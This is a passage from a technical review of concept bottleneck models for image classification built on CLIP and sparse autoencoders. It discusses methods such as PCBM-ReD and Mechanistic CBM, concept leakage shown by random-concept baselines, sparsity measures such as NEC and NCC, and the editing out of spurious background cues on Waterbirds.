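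They also summarise a whole class by averaging the word weights over its images. For the ImageNet class "curly-coated retriever", the main words included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe a black retriever with curly fur well. "Monarch butterfly" was linked to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images contained purple flowers. These summaries describe what CLIP represents in the images, whereas the class explanations of Rao and colleagues also include the classifier's weights. A word can therefore be prominent in a SpLiCE summary even if a classifier gives it no weight.

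In a user study with 20 ImageNet images, people rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the images and more informative than the explanations from two earlier concept methods, including Label-free CBM.

### PCBM-ReD: latents as a source of suggestions

*Concepts from Representations* introduces a design called PCBM-ReD, which starts with a sparse autoencoder and ends with text embeddings:

1. Train an autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of the task's own training images.
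2. For each latent, take the 20 images that activate it most. Have a multimodal language model (Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters) describe the visual features that help to identify what each image shows.
3. Have a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, suggest 10 concepts that the descriptions have in common.
4. Have DeepSeek-V3 rate the suggestions from 1 to 10, and keep those above 6. The instructions favour visible, distinctive features and discourage shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds.
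5. Choose concepts one at a time. Each choice is the concept whose text embedding most reduces the error in reconstructing the images' embeddings.
6. Rewrite each image embedding as a weighted sum of the chosen text embeddings, discard the remainder and train a linear classifier on the sum.

If $t_j$ is the text embedding of concept $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight in the image, the score of class $k$ is

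$$s_k = w_k \cdot \sum_j \beta_j t_j + b_k = \sum_j \beta_j\,(w_k \cdot t_j) + b_k$$

The contribution of concept $j$ is therefore $\beta_j\,(w_k \cdot t_j)$. The classifier doesn't use the latents. A concept might not describe what its latent detects, because the first language model looks for features that identify the object, and these may differ from the ones that activate the latent.

The concepts are phrases, so they can be more specific than single words. For example, one reason for the class "notebook" was "a QWERTY keyboard layout". But some of the phrases are wrong, such as "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" for a Tibetan terrier.

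The main tests covered 11 datasets, including food, aircraft, skin tumours and satellite images, and used a large CLIP encoder. The accuracies (in %) were:

| Classifier | Average of 11 datasets | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on all labels** | | | |
| Linear probe | 87.38 | 83.90 | 84.54 |
| PCBM-ReD | 86.97 | 84.48 | 84.80 |
| LaBo | 85.72 | 83.97 | 81.90 |
| **Zero-shot** | | | |
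| CLIP | 69.69 | 72.90 | 62.19 |
| PCBM-ReD | 69.73 | 72.89 | 62.03 |

On ImageNet and CUB, PCBM-ReD did slightly better than the linear probe. However, the probe's results come from earlier work that used CLIP's vectors before their final projection into the space shared with text, so the two classifiers had different input vectors. With the ResNet-50 encoder, average accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB was 76.9% for PCBM-ReD, 74.5% for Discover-then-Name and 77.0% for the linear probe.

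PCBM-ReD also beat LaBo by 5.01 points on average when trained with only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class. Its concepts still came from all the training images, without their labels. The method can therefore work with few labels, but these tests don't show whether it works with few images.

The accuracy is probably high largely because the bottleneck discards little information. The number of concepts with non-zero weight in each image was a setting, and the search for its best value started at 650. An embedding from the large encoder has 768 numbers, and any 768 linearly independent vectors (none is a weighted sum of the others) can rebuild every such embedding exactly, whatever the vectors mean. With 650 or more concepts, a classifier should therefore perform almost like one trained on the original embeddings, and zero-shot accuracy should hardly change, which is what the table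 shows.

Tests with smaller bottlenecks are more informative about the concepts. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and almost stopped improving at 300. Concepts chosen to reduce reconstruction error did better than randomly chosen ones, especially in small bottlenecks.

The explanations are less complete because hundreds of concepts are active and the published examples show only the three that contribute most. The rule against background concepts adds to this problem. If DeepSeek-V3 rejects "water" as a shortcut, a nearly exact reconstruction still carries information about water, spread over other concepts, and the classifier could use it without any explanation mentioning it.

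Thirty-nine volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations above LaBo's, except for food images, where they rated them lower. They judged whether the concepts were visible features, whether they described the image and whether they had a clear causal link to the prediction. All the predictions were correct. People can't tell from a picture and three phrases whether the classifier used a concept, only whether it sounds like a plausible reason.

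### What each design needs

| | Discover-then-Name | SpLiCE | PCBM-ReD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | CLIP, for naming | CLIP | CLIP, or another encoder with changes |
| Dictionary training | Once, on about 3 million images | None | For each dataset |
| Vocabulary | 20,000 words | 15,000 words and phrases | Written by language models |
| Labelled images | For each task | None for zero-shot use | For each task, but none for zero-shot use |
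| Language model calls | None | None | To describe images, and to suggest and rate concepts |

Discover-then-Name needs CLIP only to name its latents. If the names came from activation patterns or a multimodal language model instead, the same linear layer would work on latents from other encoders. The PCBM-ReD paper proposes replacing each of the method's text embeddings with a direction learned from images that a language model has sorted by whether they contain the concept.

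PCBM-ReD can require many language model calls. An embedding of 768 numbers and a dictionary four times as wide give 3,072 latents. Ten suggestions for each would produce about 30,000 phrases to rate, and the process has to be repeated for every dataset. General-purpose models may also lack the vocabulary for specialised images. PCBM-ReD gives this as a likely difficulty with skin tumours, where the method reached 81.4% accuracy and the linear probe 83.2%.

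In Discover-then-Name, changing the vocabulary after training doesn't change any predictions, so a bad name harms only the explanation. In SpLiCE and PCBM-ReD, the words determine the concept scores, so a vocabulary that leaves out something important can make the classifier less accurate. An accuracy test can therefore reveal a poor vocabulary in those two designs, but in Discover-then-Name someone has to check the names directly.

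## Does the classifier really decide by the named concepts?

Discover-then-Name's predictions don't depend on the names of its latents, so its accuracy can't show whether it decides by the concepts in its explanations. A bottleneck can be accurate because of leakage, which happens when the concept scores carry information about the class that isn't part of what the concept names mean.

One source of leakage is the exact size of a score. Suppose a model scores "curved beak" at 0.71 for one species and 0.78 for another. Both scores mean the beak is probably curved, but the class layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

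A concept score can also rest on evidence other than the named concept. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole. Such a score can be right for most birds, but the class layer learns to use it as evidence of the species. If someone looks at the beak and corrects the score, the effect on the prediction may have little to do with beaks.

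### Random directions can copy a linear probe

Suppose a linear probe gives a class the score $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is an activation vector with $n$ numbers. Suppose also that a bottleneck computes $m$ concept scores $c = Rz$, where every entry of the matrix $R$ is a random number. These scores are meaningless, whatever names someone gives them.

If $m \ge n$, the scores almost certainly determine $z$ completely, because $n$ random directions are linearly independent with probability 1. A matrix $R^+$, called the pseudoinverse of $R$, then recovers the activation: $R^+c = R^+Rz = z$. Therefore

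$$w \cdot z + b = w \cdot (R^+ c) + b = \big((R^+)^\top w\big) \cdot c + b$$

A class layer with weights $(R^+)^\top w$ gives exactly the same score as the probe. For example, if the concept scores are $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$, and the probe computes $3z_1 + z_2$, then the class layer $2c_1 + c_2$ gives the same result, even if the concepts are called "beak" and "jazz".

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this result and a bound for smaller bottlenecks. When $m < n$, the expected squared error of the best copy is at most

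$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line to zero as the number of random concepts approaches $n$. The copy generally requires a dense layer, in which almost every concept has a weight for every class.

### A sparse autoencoder's latents can copy one too

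A sparse autoencoder applies a ReLU to its latents, so the argument about random directions does not carry over directly. But its decoder is linear: $\hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$. Applying a probe with weights $v$ and constant $b$ to the reconstruction gives

$$v \cdot \hat{z} + b = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top v) \cdot a + (v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b)$$

To copy the probe onto the latents, give latent $i$ the weight $d_i \cdot v$, where $d_i$ is its dictionary vector. The copy differs from the original probe only by $v \cdot (z - \hat{z})$, the part of the score that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. (A class layer without a constant, like the one in Discover-then-Name, also loses the term in brackets.)

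In the toy dictionary from the first section, the activation was $(1.2,\ 2.1,\ 1.0)$, with "feathers" active at 2 and "water" at 1. A probe with $v = (2,\ 1,\ 0)$ and no constant term gives this activation a score of 4.5. The copied weights are 2.0 for "feathers" and 0.6 for "water". Multiplying each concept's value by its weight gives $2 \times 2.0 + 1 \times 0.6 = 4.6$, and the names play no part in the calculation.

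Real autoencoders can preserve almost all of a classifier's accuracy. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the final activations of trained image classifiers with reconstructions, the classifiers kept about 98% of their accuracy on the CUB bird dataset and 97% on ImageNet. On average, about 8 latents were active per image on CUB and 39 on ImageNet. A copied probe could therefore produce short explanations as well as accurate predictions.

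Unlike random directions, the latents may represent real concepts that the network uses, but accuracy alone can't confirm this.

### Random words as concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found the same effect with CLIP. They scored bird images by their similarity to short phrases and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 phrases, as many as the embedding has dimensions, phrases made of random English words worked as well as bird attributes written by GPT-3. Accuracy fell only slightly with 256 random phrases, but sharply with 64.

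They suggest that the embeddings of random phrases point in almost unrelated directions and so preserve most of the image embedding. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions. Such phrases did worse than random ones in large sets but better in small sets, where the meaning of each phrase mattered more.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet using random strings of letters as concepts and, separately, using terms from Roman law. Their concept layer and class layer were both linear, so together they formed a single linear classifier. They conclude that such a model's predictions do not depend on its concept set. This holds only with enough independent concept directions, but they used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in the activation vector.

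Their remedy is to put a ReLU inside the network that predicts the concept scores. With this change, the choice of concepts mattered, and irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by about 25 points. But the classifier still reached roughly 60% accuracy with irrelevant concepts, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the flat list of concepts with a hierarchy of decisions. With random concepts, this design reached 75% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. That is lower than the accuracy of a flat bottleneck with the same number of concepts, but far above the 10% expected from guessing.

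### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Since a copied probe generally needs many weights, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing bottlenecks that use equally few. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[w_{ki} \neq 0]$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $w_{ki}$ is the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. At an NEC of 5, a person can read every concept that affects a typical class.

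The top few concepts of a denser classifier are not enough to explain its predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, the predictions changed for 49% of images in Label-free CBM and 81% in LaBo, two earlier bottleneck models that use concepts written by language models.

They also measured how well an untrained, random concept layer does at an NEC of 5 (accuracies in %):

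| Encoder | Dataset | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | CUB | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

The limit worked fairly well with CLIP. But when the encoder was already trained to recognise the bird species, five random directions per species gave 68.9% accuracy and beat Label-free CBM. Such an encoder probably separates the species so clearly that almost any few directions can tell them apart. A low NEC therefore does little to prevent leakage when the encoder has been trained on the same classes.

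De Santis and colleagues extended the measure to individual decisions. A class may need many concepts to cover its different appearances, even if each image needs only a few. With three classes, for instance, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole classifier. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) counts how many concepts account for a share $\tau$ of a class score, usually 95%. Let $u_{ki}(x) = |w_{ki}\,c_i(x)|$ be the size of concept $i$'s contribution to class $k$ for image $x$, and let $u_{k(1)} \ge u_{k(2)} \ge \dots$ be the same contributions in descending order. Then

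$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{x}\sum_{k}\min\Big\{q : \sum_{s=1}^{q} u_{k(s)}(x) \ge \tau \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_{ki}(x)\Big\}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. Here is an invented count for one image, two classes and five concepts:

| | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Class B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

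The threshold is 9.5 for both classes. Class A reaches it with three concepts ($6.0 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 9.6$) and class B with four ($4.0 + 3.0 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 9.8$), so the NCC is 3.5. The NEC is 5, because all the weights are non-zero.

With $\tau = 1$, the NCC equals the NEC if no concept score is exactly zero. Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero for any given image, so a classifier that uses them directly can have a low NCC and a high NEC.

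### Mechanistic CBM

De Santis and colleagues used the NCC to evaluate their Mechanistic CBM, which takes its concepts from a network already trained on the task:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's final activations, and discard latents that are rarely or never active.
2. Name the remaining latents with GPT-4.1.
3. For each concept, choose up to 500 images that activate the latent, mostly strongly, and an equal number that don't. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether each image shows the named concept.
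4. Train a new concept layer to predict these labels from the network's activations.
5. Train a sparse linear classifier on the predicted concept scores.

Using the latents only to choose which concepts to include and which images to label gives some protection against wrong names. The new detector learns from images that GPT-4.1 labels as matching the name, whatever the original latent responded to.

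The labels also matter in this design. GPT-4.1 labelled images in grids of 25, with another grid of strongly activating images for reference. In a test on CUB's attributes, its answers matched the human labels 69.5% of the time. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

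At an NCC of 5, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Classifier | Encoder | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no bottleneck | Trained on the task | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Mechanistic CBM | Trained on the task | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Label-free CBM | Trained on the task | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 35.4 | 46.7 |

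Mechanistic CBM lost only 3 to 7 points of accuracy compared with the original network. Discover-then-Name lost far more when concepts were limited. Its ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/16 was 79.5% without a limit, higher than that of the network behind Mechanistic CBM, but fell to 60.2% at an NCC of 5. About 19 points of its accuracy therefore depend on many small contributions that a short explanation leaves out.

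The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the encoders differ. Mechanistic CBM starts from a network trained on the same classes, while Discover-then-Name uses CLIP, which has had no such training. De Santis and colleagues did not train a sparse classifier directly on the latents of the task-trained network, a test that would have shown whether relabelling the concepts raises or lowers accuracy.

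A classifier might do fairly well with few concepts even if its dictionary is random. Korznikov and colleagues predicted concepts from five latents in a language model, scoring 0.85 with a trained autoencoder and 0.77 with one whose dictionary vectors stayed random. If the gap were similarly small for images, finding that five latents contribute to a classification would be weak evidence that they represent five meaningful concepts.

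### How much leakage remains

De Santis and colleagues ran their own random-word tests on CUB, replacing the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza". They first tested VLG-CBM, the most accurate method in the earlier table. It trains its concept detectors on labels from an object detector, but checks each image only for the concepts assigned to its class. A concept marked as present only in images of one species is almost a label for that species. With random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5. Its high accuracy with few concepts is therefore poor evidence that it uses their meaning.

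Asking about every concept in every image lowered VLG-CBM's accuracy for both real and random concepts, with the real ones doing slightly better at a low NCC. Mechanistic CBM showed a clearer advantage for real concepts at an NCC of 3 to 5, but at 10 or more it was about as accurate with random phrases. The advantage at low NCC is not due to the names alone, because GPT-4.1 received reference images only for the real concepts.

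The two papers' results on CUB can also be compared, since both used a ResNet-18 that identified about 76.7% of the birds correctly. At an NEC of 5, Mechanistic CBM reached 72.5% accuracy and the random concept layer of Srivastava and colleagues reached 68.9%. The same comparison on ImageNet gives 71.2% and 41.5%, a much larger gap and therefore much better evidence that the chosen concepts matter.

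Labelling the training images with an open model, InternVL3.5, instead of GPT-4.1 gave similar evidence. De Santis and colleagues measured how well the concept layer ranked images that show a concept above images that don't, with 0.5 being chance. The test labels came from the same model as the training labels. On the bird dataset CUB, the switch lowered the concept score from 0.90 to 0.74, but species accuracy only from 73.7% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, a similar fall in the concept score came with a drop in accuracy from 72.2% to 56.8%. If the bird classifier depended on correct concepts, much worse concept detection should have lowered its accuracy more.

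De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the NCC does not eliminate leakage, since random words still do much better than chance. They also note that the concept layer remains opaque. For one skin lesion, setting the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero changed a wrong diagnosis into the right one. This shows that the classifier used that score, but not what in the image produced it.

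### Whether the scores follow the visible evidence

Saralajew and colleagues tested how accurately classifiers could identify bird species from concepts alone. They gave several types of classifier the human labels for 112 attributes of each photograph, without the image. The best reached 37.5% accuracy. Yan and colleagues reached 47.4% using human labels for all 312 attributes in the CUB dataset. Bottleneck models that receive the image often exceed 70%.

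The human labels are noisy and record only whether an attribute is present, so 37.5% is not a strict limit for a model that decides only by the named attributes. But the figure shows that the attributes in these labels explain only part of the usual accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues traced some of the rest to the standard training labels, which are identical for every image of a species. The standard labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, often because a feature isn't visible in the photograph. A model that matches the standard labels 95% of the time must therefore be inferring some features from the species.

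They then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. A linear classifier on the scores reached 72% accuracy when the encoder could use the whole bird, 43% when each score came from a patch 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Small patches caused part of this loss by making the attributes harder to recognise, but agreement with the attribute labels fell much less at first, from 96% to 90% with 33-pixel patches. Most of the information about the species therefore came from outside the patch.

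Even using small patches did not ensure that a score came from the right body part. When Saralajew and colleagues used the standard labels, the strongest patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the model often inferred the rest from the head. With labels for individual photographs, these figures were 59% and 46%. Mechanistic CBM also uses labels for individual images, generated by GPT-4.1, which should weaken this shortcut, but its concept layer still works from a vector for the whole image.

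Another test used a concept embedding model, which passes the classifier a vector for each concept as well as a score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone reading the scores would have seen almost no sign of what had changed the prediction.

Saralajew and colleagues don't consider all leakage harmful. If the concept list is incomplete, extra information may be necessary for good accuracy. They advise finding out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

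### Accuracy at the expense of correct concepts

A classifier limited to a few active concepts may still use the wrong ones. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compared several ways of selecting a few concepts for each image and checked the selections against human labels. They call a model flexible if it can improve its accuracy by using concepts that help separate the classes but are wrong for the image.

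Two models with the same large CLIP encoder show the trade-off on CUB:

| | Concept scores from CLIP's text similarity | Concept detectors trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Active concepts per image, out of 312 | about 51 | about 11 |
| Precision of active concepts | 15.3% | 53.8% |

In the more accurate model, only about 8 of the 51 concepts active for a typical image matched the labels, a precision of about 16%. Choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 9% for the two birds that Panousis and Marcos illustrate, which had 28 and 30 labelled attributes.

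Their measure, Clarity, combines the share of inactive concepts $S$, the precision $P$ and the accuracy $A$ in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A}$$

A low value for any of the three keeps the result low. The more accurate model scores 0.33 and the less accurate one 0.72. Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for a series of images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Across models, people's average confidence correlated with Clarity at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94, and people tended to have less confidence in more accurate models. The study shows which explanations people find convincing, but it doesn't show which concepts caused the predictions. Clarity also requires human concept labels, so it can't be computed for most dictionaries.

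### Tests on artificial data

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided noisy labels by generating pictures of robots whose body parts determine their type by a known rule. They could then replace every concept score with its true value and see whether the prediction improved.

When an ordinary bottleneck used the concepts from the true rule, corrections raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of a network without a bottleneck. When it was trained on labels from CLIP instead of the true labels, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Corrections also lowered accuracy when a language model had written the concepts, from 72.7% to 64.1%.

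To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. A score of 0.6 became 1 and 0.4 became 0, so no concept changed from present to absent. For the automatically produced concepts, accuracy fell by about as much as it had after the corrections. These models' predictions had depended on the exact sizes of the scores, which any correction erased. Some of that information may have been legitimate, since a score of 0.6 can reflect real uncertainty. But with the concepts from the true rule, the true values helped more than the model's own answers.

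They found the same fall in accuracy on two real datasets. None of these tests used sparse autoencoder latents, whose activations vary even more freely than scores between 0 and 1. A similar test of Discover-then-Name would replace each active latent's activation with its average when active, and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses.

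## Can spurious cues be found and removed through the bottleneck?

Suppose a classifier uses two latents to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a positive score means "waterbird". One latent responds to the body shape of a landbird and the other to water. For a landbird photographed in front of a lake, the invented numbers are:

| Latent | Activation | Weight towards "waterbird" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
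| bird shape | 1.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| water | 2.0 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Total score | | | +0.4 |

The classifier wrongly predicts "waterbird". Deleting the water latent's weight changes the score to −1.8 and corrects the prediction. This edit needs no retraining and, unlike ablation inside the encoder, does not change the image encoder.

The deletion works here because the bird-shape latent has enough influence by itself. If water had separated the training images so well that bird shape got a weight of only −0.1, the deletion would leave a score of −0.12, and almost any other latent could reverse its sign. The deletion would be incomplete if the bird-shape latent also responded to water, which is a form of leakage.

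### Finding a suspicious cue

The most direct way to find a spurious cue is to read the names of the latents with the largest weights for each class. In a classifier that Rao and colleagues trained on bird photographs, the top five latents for "waterbird" included "beach" and "canoeing", which describe the setting. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the class, since "beach" would be a valid cue for "seashore". A latent with a large weight can still have little overall effect if it is active in only one image in 1,000.

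*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) partly automates the search for spurious cues in a learned dictionary of CLIP concepts. The method compares each concept with descriptions that combine a type of bird and a background. A concept counts as spurious if its best-matching descriptions share a background but mention different birds. The method then sets that concept's coefficient to zero, rebuilds the image embedding and classifies it zero-shot. Someone still has to suspect the background to write the descriptions.

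Another way to find a cue is to change one concept in an embedding and watch the classifier's output. This also works for classifiers that don't use latents as inputs. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings to predict the gender labels in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.99. They first compared its predictions with the activations of six named latents. "Bearded" was associated with predictions of "male", "blondes" with "female", and "glasses" modestly with "male".

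They then took one photograph of a woman and one of a man, raised these three latents one at a time, decoded the result into an embedding and ran the classifier again. The predictions moved in the directions expected from the associations.

For a classifier this simple, the effect can be calculated without editing any photographs. If the classifier has weights $v$ and latent $i$ has dictionary vector $d_i$, raising the latent by $\delta$ changes the score by

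$$\delta\,(d_i \cdot v)$$

as long as nothing rescales the embedding afterwards. The change is the same for every image, so a researcher could rank all 6,144 latents in the dictionary by $d_i \cdot v$ and inspect the most influential ones.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also noticed that the predicted probabilities levelled off as they raised a latent, and they suggest that these plateaus help measure an association's strength. But a probability has to level off near 0 or 1. If each step lowers the score by 2, a probability of 88% falls to 50%, then 12%, then 2%. The slope of the score, $d_i \cdot v$, is the same at every step, so it is a better measure.

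None of this shows that the cues cause many mistakes. With an F1 score of 0.99, the classifier makes few mistakes on this dataset, and a beard is reasonable evidence for the label "male". Blond hair is a more doubtful cue, and measuring accuracy on blond men would show whether it causes mistakes.

### Keeping only the bird concepts

Rao and colleagues tested the removal of spurious cues on Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of Waterbirds. In its training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. The test images contain all four combinations of bird and background.

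This is hard for methods that learn from the rare combinations. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), for example, can't give more weight to a group with no images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.2% with the rare groups in the training data and 27.6% without them.

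Rao and colleagues trained a linear layer on the latents from their CLIP ResNet-50 dictionary, with a strong sparsity penalty, and kept only the five largest weights for each class. They then sorted the latents by name:

| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

Without retraining, they tried two edits: keeping only the bird concepts, and keeping only the others. The accuracies (in %) were:

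| | Overall | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 82.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 93.3 |
| Only bird concepts | 89.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| No bird concepts | 60.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

Keeping only the bird concepts cut the error rate for landbirds on water by more than half, and for waterbirds on land by about a third. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points each for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

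The reverse edit is a useful control because it also removes five latents. If removing any five had made the classifier less dependent on the background, both edits would have helped. Instead, the classifier without bird concepts got more than 70% of the unfamiliar combinations wrong, far worse than guessing, but stayed accurate on the familiar ones. It was evidently classifying mostly by background. The names therefore separated bird latents from background latents fairly well, even though "clic" has no obvious meaning and "landing" could describe a bird.

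The separation was not complete. After the edit that kept the bird concepts, the classifier still did 10.2 points better on landbirds when they were shown on land rather than water, and 20.1 points better on waterbirds when they were shown on water rather than land. Before the edit, these gaps were 27.3 and 35.8 points. The backgrounds were pasted in, so the birds themselves are unlikely to explain such large differences. A latent named "gull" may respond partly to the sea, or a busy forest background may weaken its response to the bird.

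The editing was also easy in this test. Rao and colleagues knew that the background was the spurious cue because the dataset was built that way, and they had only two classes and ten latents to sort. A classifier with 1,000 classes and five latents for each would have up to 5,000 weights to check, and a specialist dataset might contain a cue that nobody recognises as irrelevant. Rao and colleagues didn't compare the edit with a linear probe or another correction method on the same embeddings, so the results don't show that it works better than simpler methods.

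Waterbirds may not be a difficult test for every encoder. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped it from an evaluation because the models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer) did not seem to pick up the background cue. Editing out a cue can't show a benefit if the classifier wasn't using it.

### When removal makes a classifier worse

The same kind of edit has had poor results in other bottleneck models. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that score images by their CLIP similarity to written concepts. One test used photographs from MetaShift, where beds appeared mostly with cats in the training images but with dogs in the test images.

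Removing the "cat" concept from a linear bottleneck lowered its accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%. The researchers conclude that it had relied entirely on the shortcut. After the same kind of edit, the accuracy of a bottleneck that combined concepts with a non-linear function fell from 87% to 82%. Across six such shifts, removal lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the non-linear one.

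The fall to 0% is odd, because the linear model had recognised most of the beds in test images chosen to show dogs. This may be because a CLIP similarity score is rarely zero, even when the concept is absent. Suppose "cat" typically scores 0.5 and has a weight of 4 for "bed". Removing "cat" then takes about 2 points off the "bed" score in almost every image, with or without a cat, so other classes win. Replacing the "cat" score with its average would avoid most of this shift. Sparse autoencoder latents are less prone to the problem, because deleting the weight of an inactive latent doesn't change the class score.

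A concept's name can also be a poor guide to whether a classifier needs it. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues removed 13 concepts from a linear bottleneck because they were clearly irrelevant to the classes they supported, such as "fender" for "dog". Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%, so the concepts evidently carried useful information that had little to do with their names. The non-linear model had only five such concepts, and removing them lowered accuracy by about one point.

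Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested removal on the original Waterbirds dataset, where 5% of the training birds are on the unusual background. They asked six people to pick out spurious concepts in two models. PIP-Net uses typical image patches as its concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP similarity to written ones. In a separate test, a language model picked out the concepts for Post-hoc CBM. The worst-group accuracies (in %) were:

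| | PIP-Net, chosen by people | Post-hoc CBM, chosen by people | Post-hoc CBM, chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| Removed, then retrained normally | 72.5 | 33.2 | 38.0 |
| Retrained with reweighted images | 74.2 | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| Retrained with reweighted and altered images | 79.4 | 51.9 | 58.3 |

Removing spurious cues helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM got worse because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since Rao and colleagues' classifier had only ten latents and still improved. A shift in the class scores, as in the bed example, might have contributed. After the language model's edits, average accuracy was still 64.6%, which would be consistent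 with a classifier that put most images in one class.

After people removed background concepts from Post-hoc CBM, ordinary retraining brought the background cue back through other concepts. "Water" and "bamboo" were among the retrained model's most important concepts. The background still predicted the class in the training images, so any concept that tracked it helped the model classify them.

Reweighting deals with this by changing how much each image counts. Ideally, an image of class $y$ with background $c$ would get the weight

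$$u = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)}$$

which makes class and background independent in the weighted data. With the group counts given in the first section, each waterbird on land would count about 14.7 times and each waterbird on water about 0.27 times. Enouen and Galhotra don't use background labels. They estimate the weights from the scores of the concepts that the user rejected, so a person labels a few concepts instead of thousands of images.

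For Post-hoc CBM, reweighting alone did far better than deletion, though its results had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. For PIP-Net, reweighting alone did no better than deletion, and a clear advantage appeared only when Enouen and Galhotra also pasted patches showing the rejected concepts into some of the training images. Reweighting also needs some images that break the pattern, and Waterbirds-100 has no waterbirds on land to count more heavily. The comparison therefore favours retraining when such images exist, but deleting a weight is still possible when they don't.

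### Correcting a concept for one image

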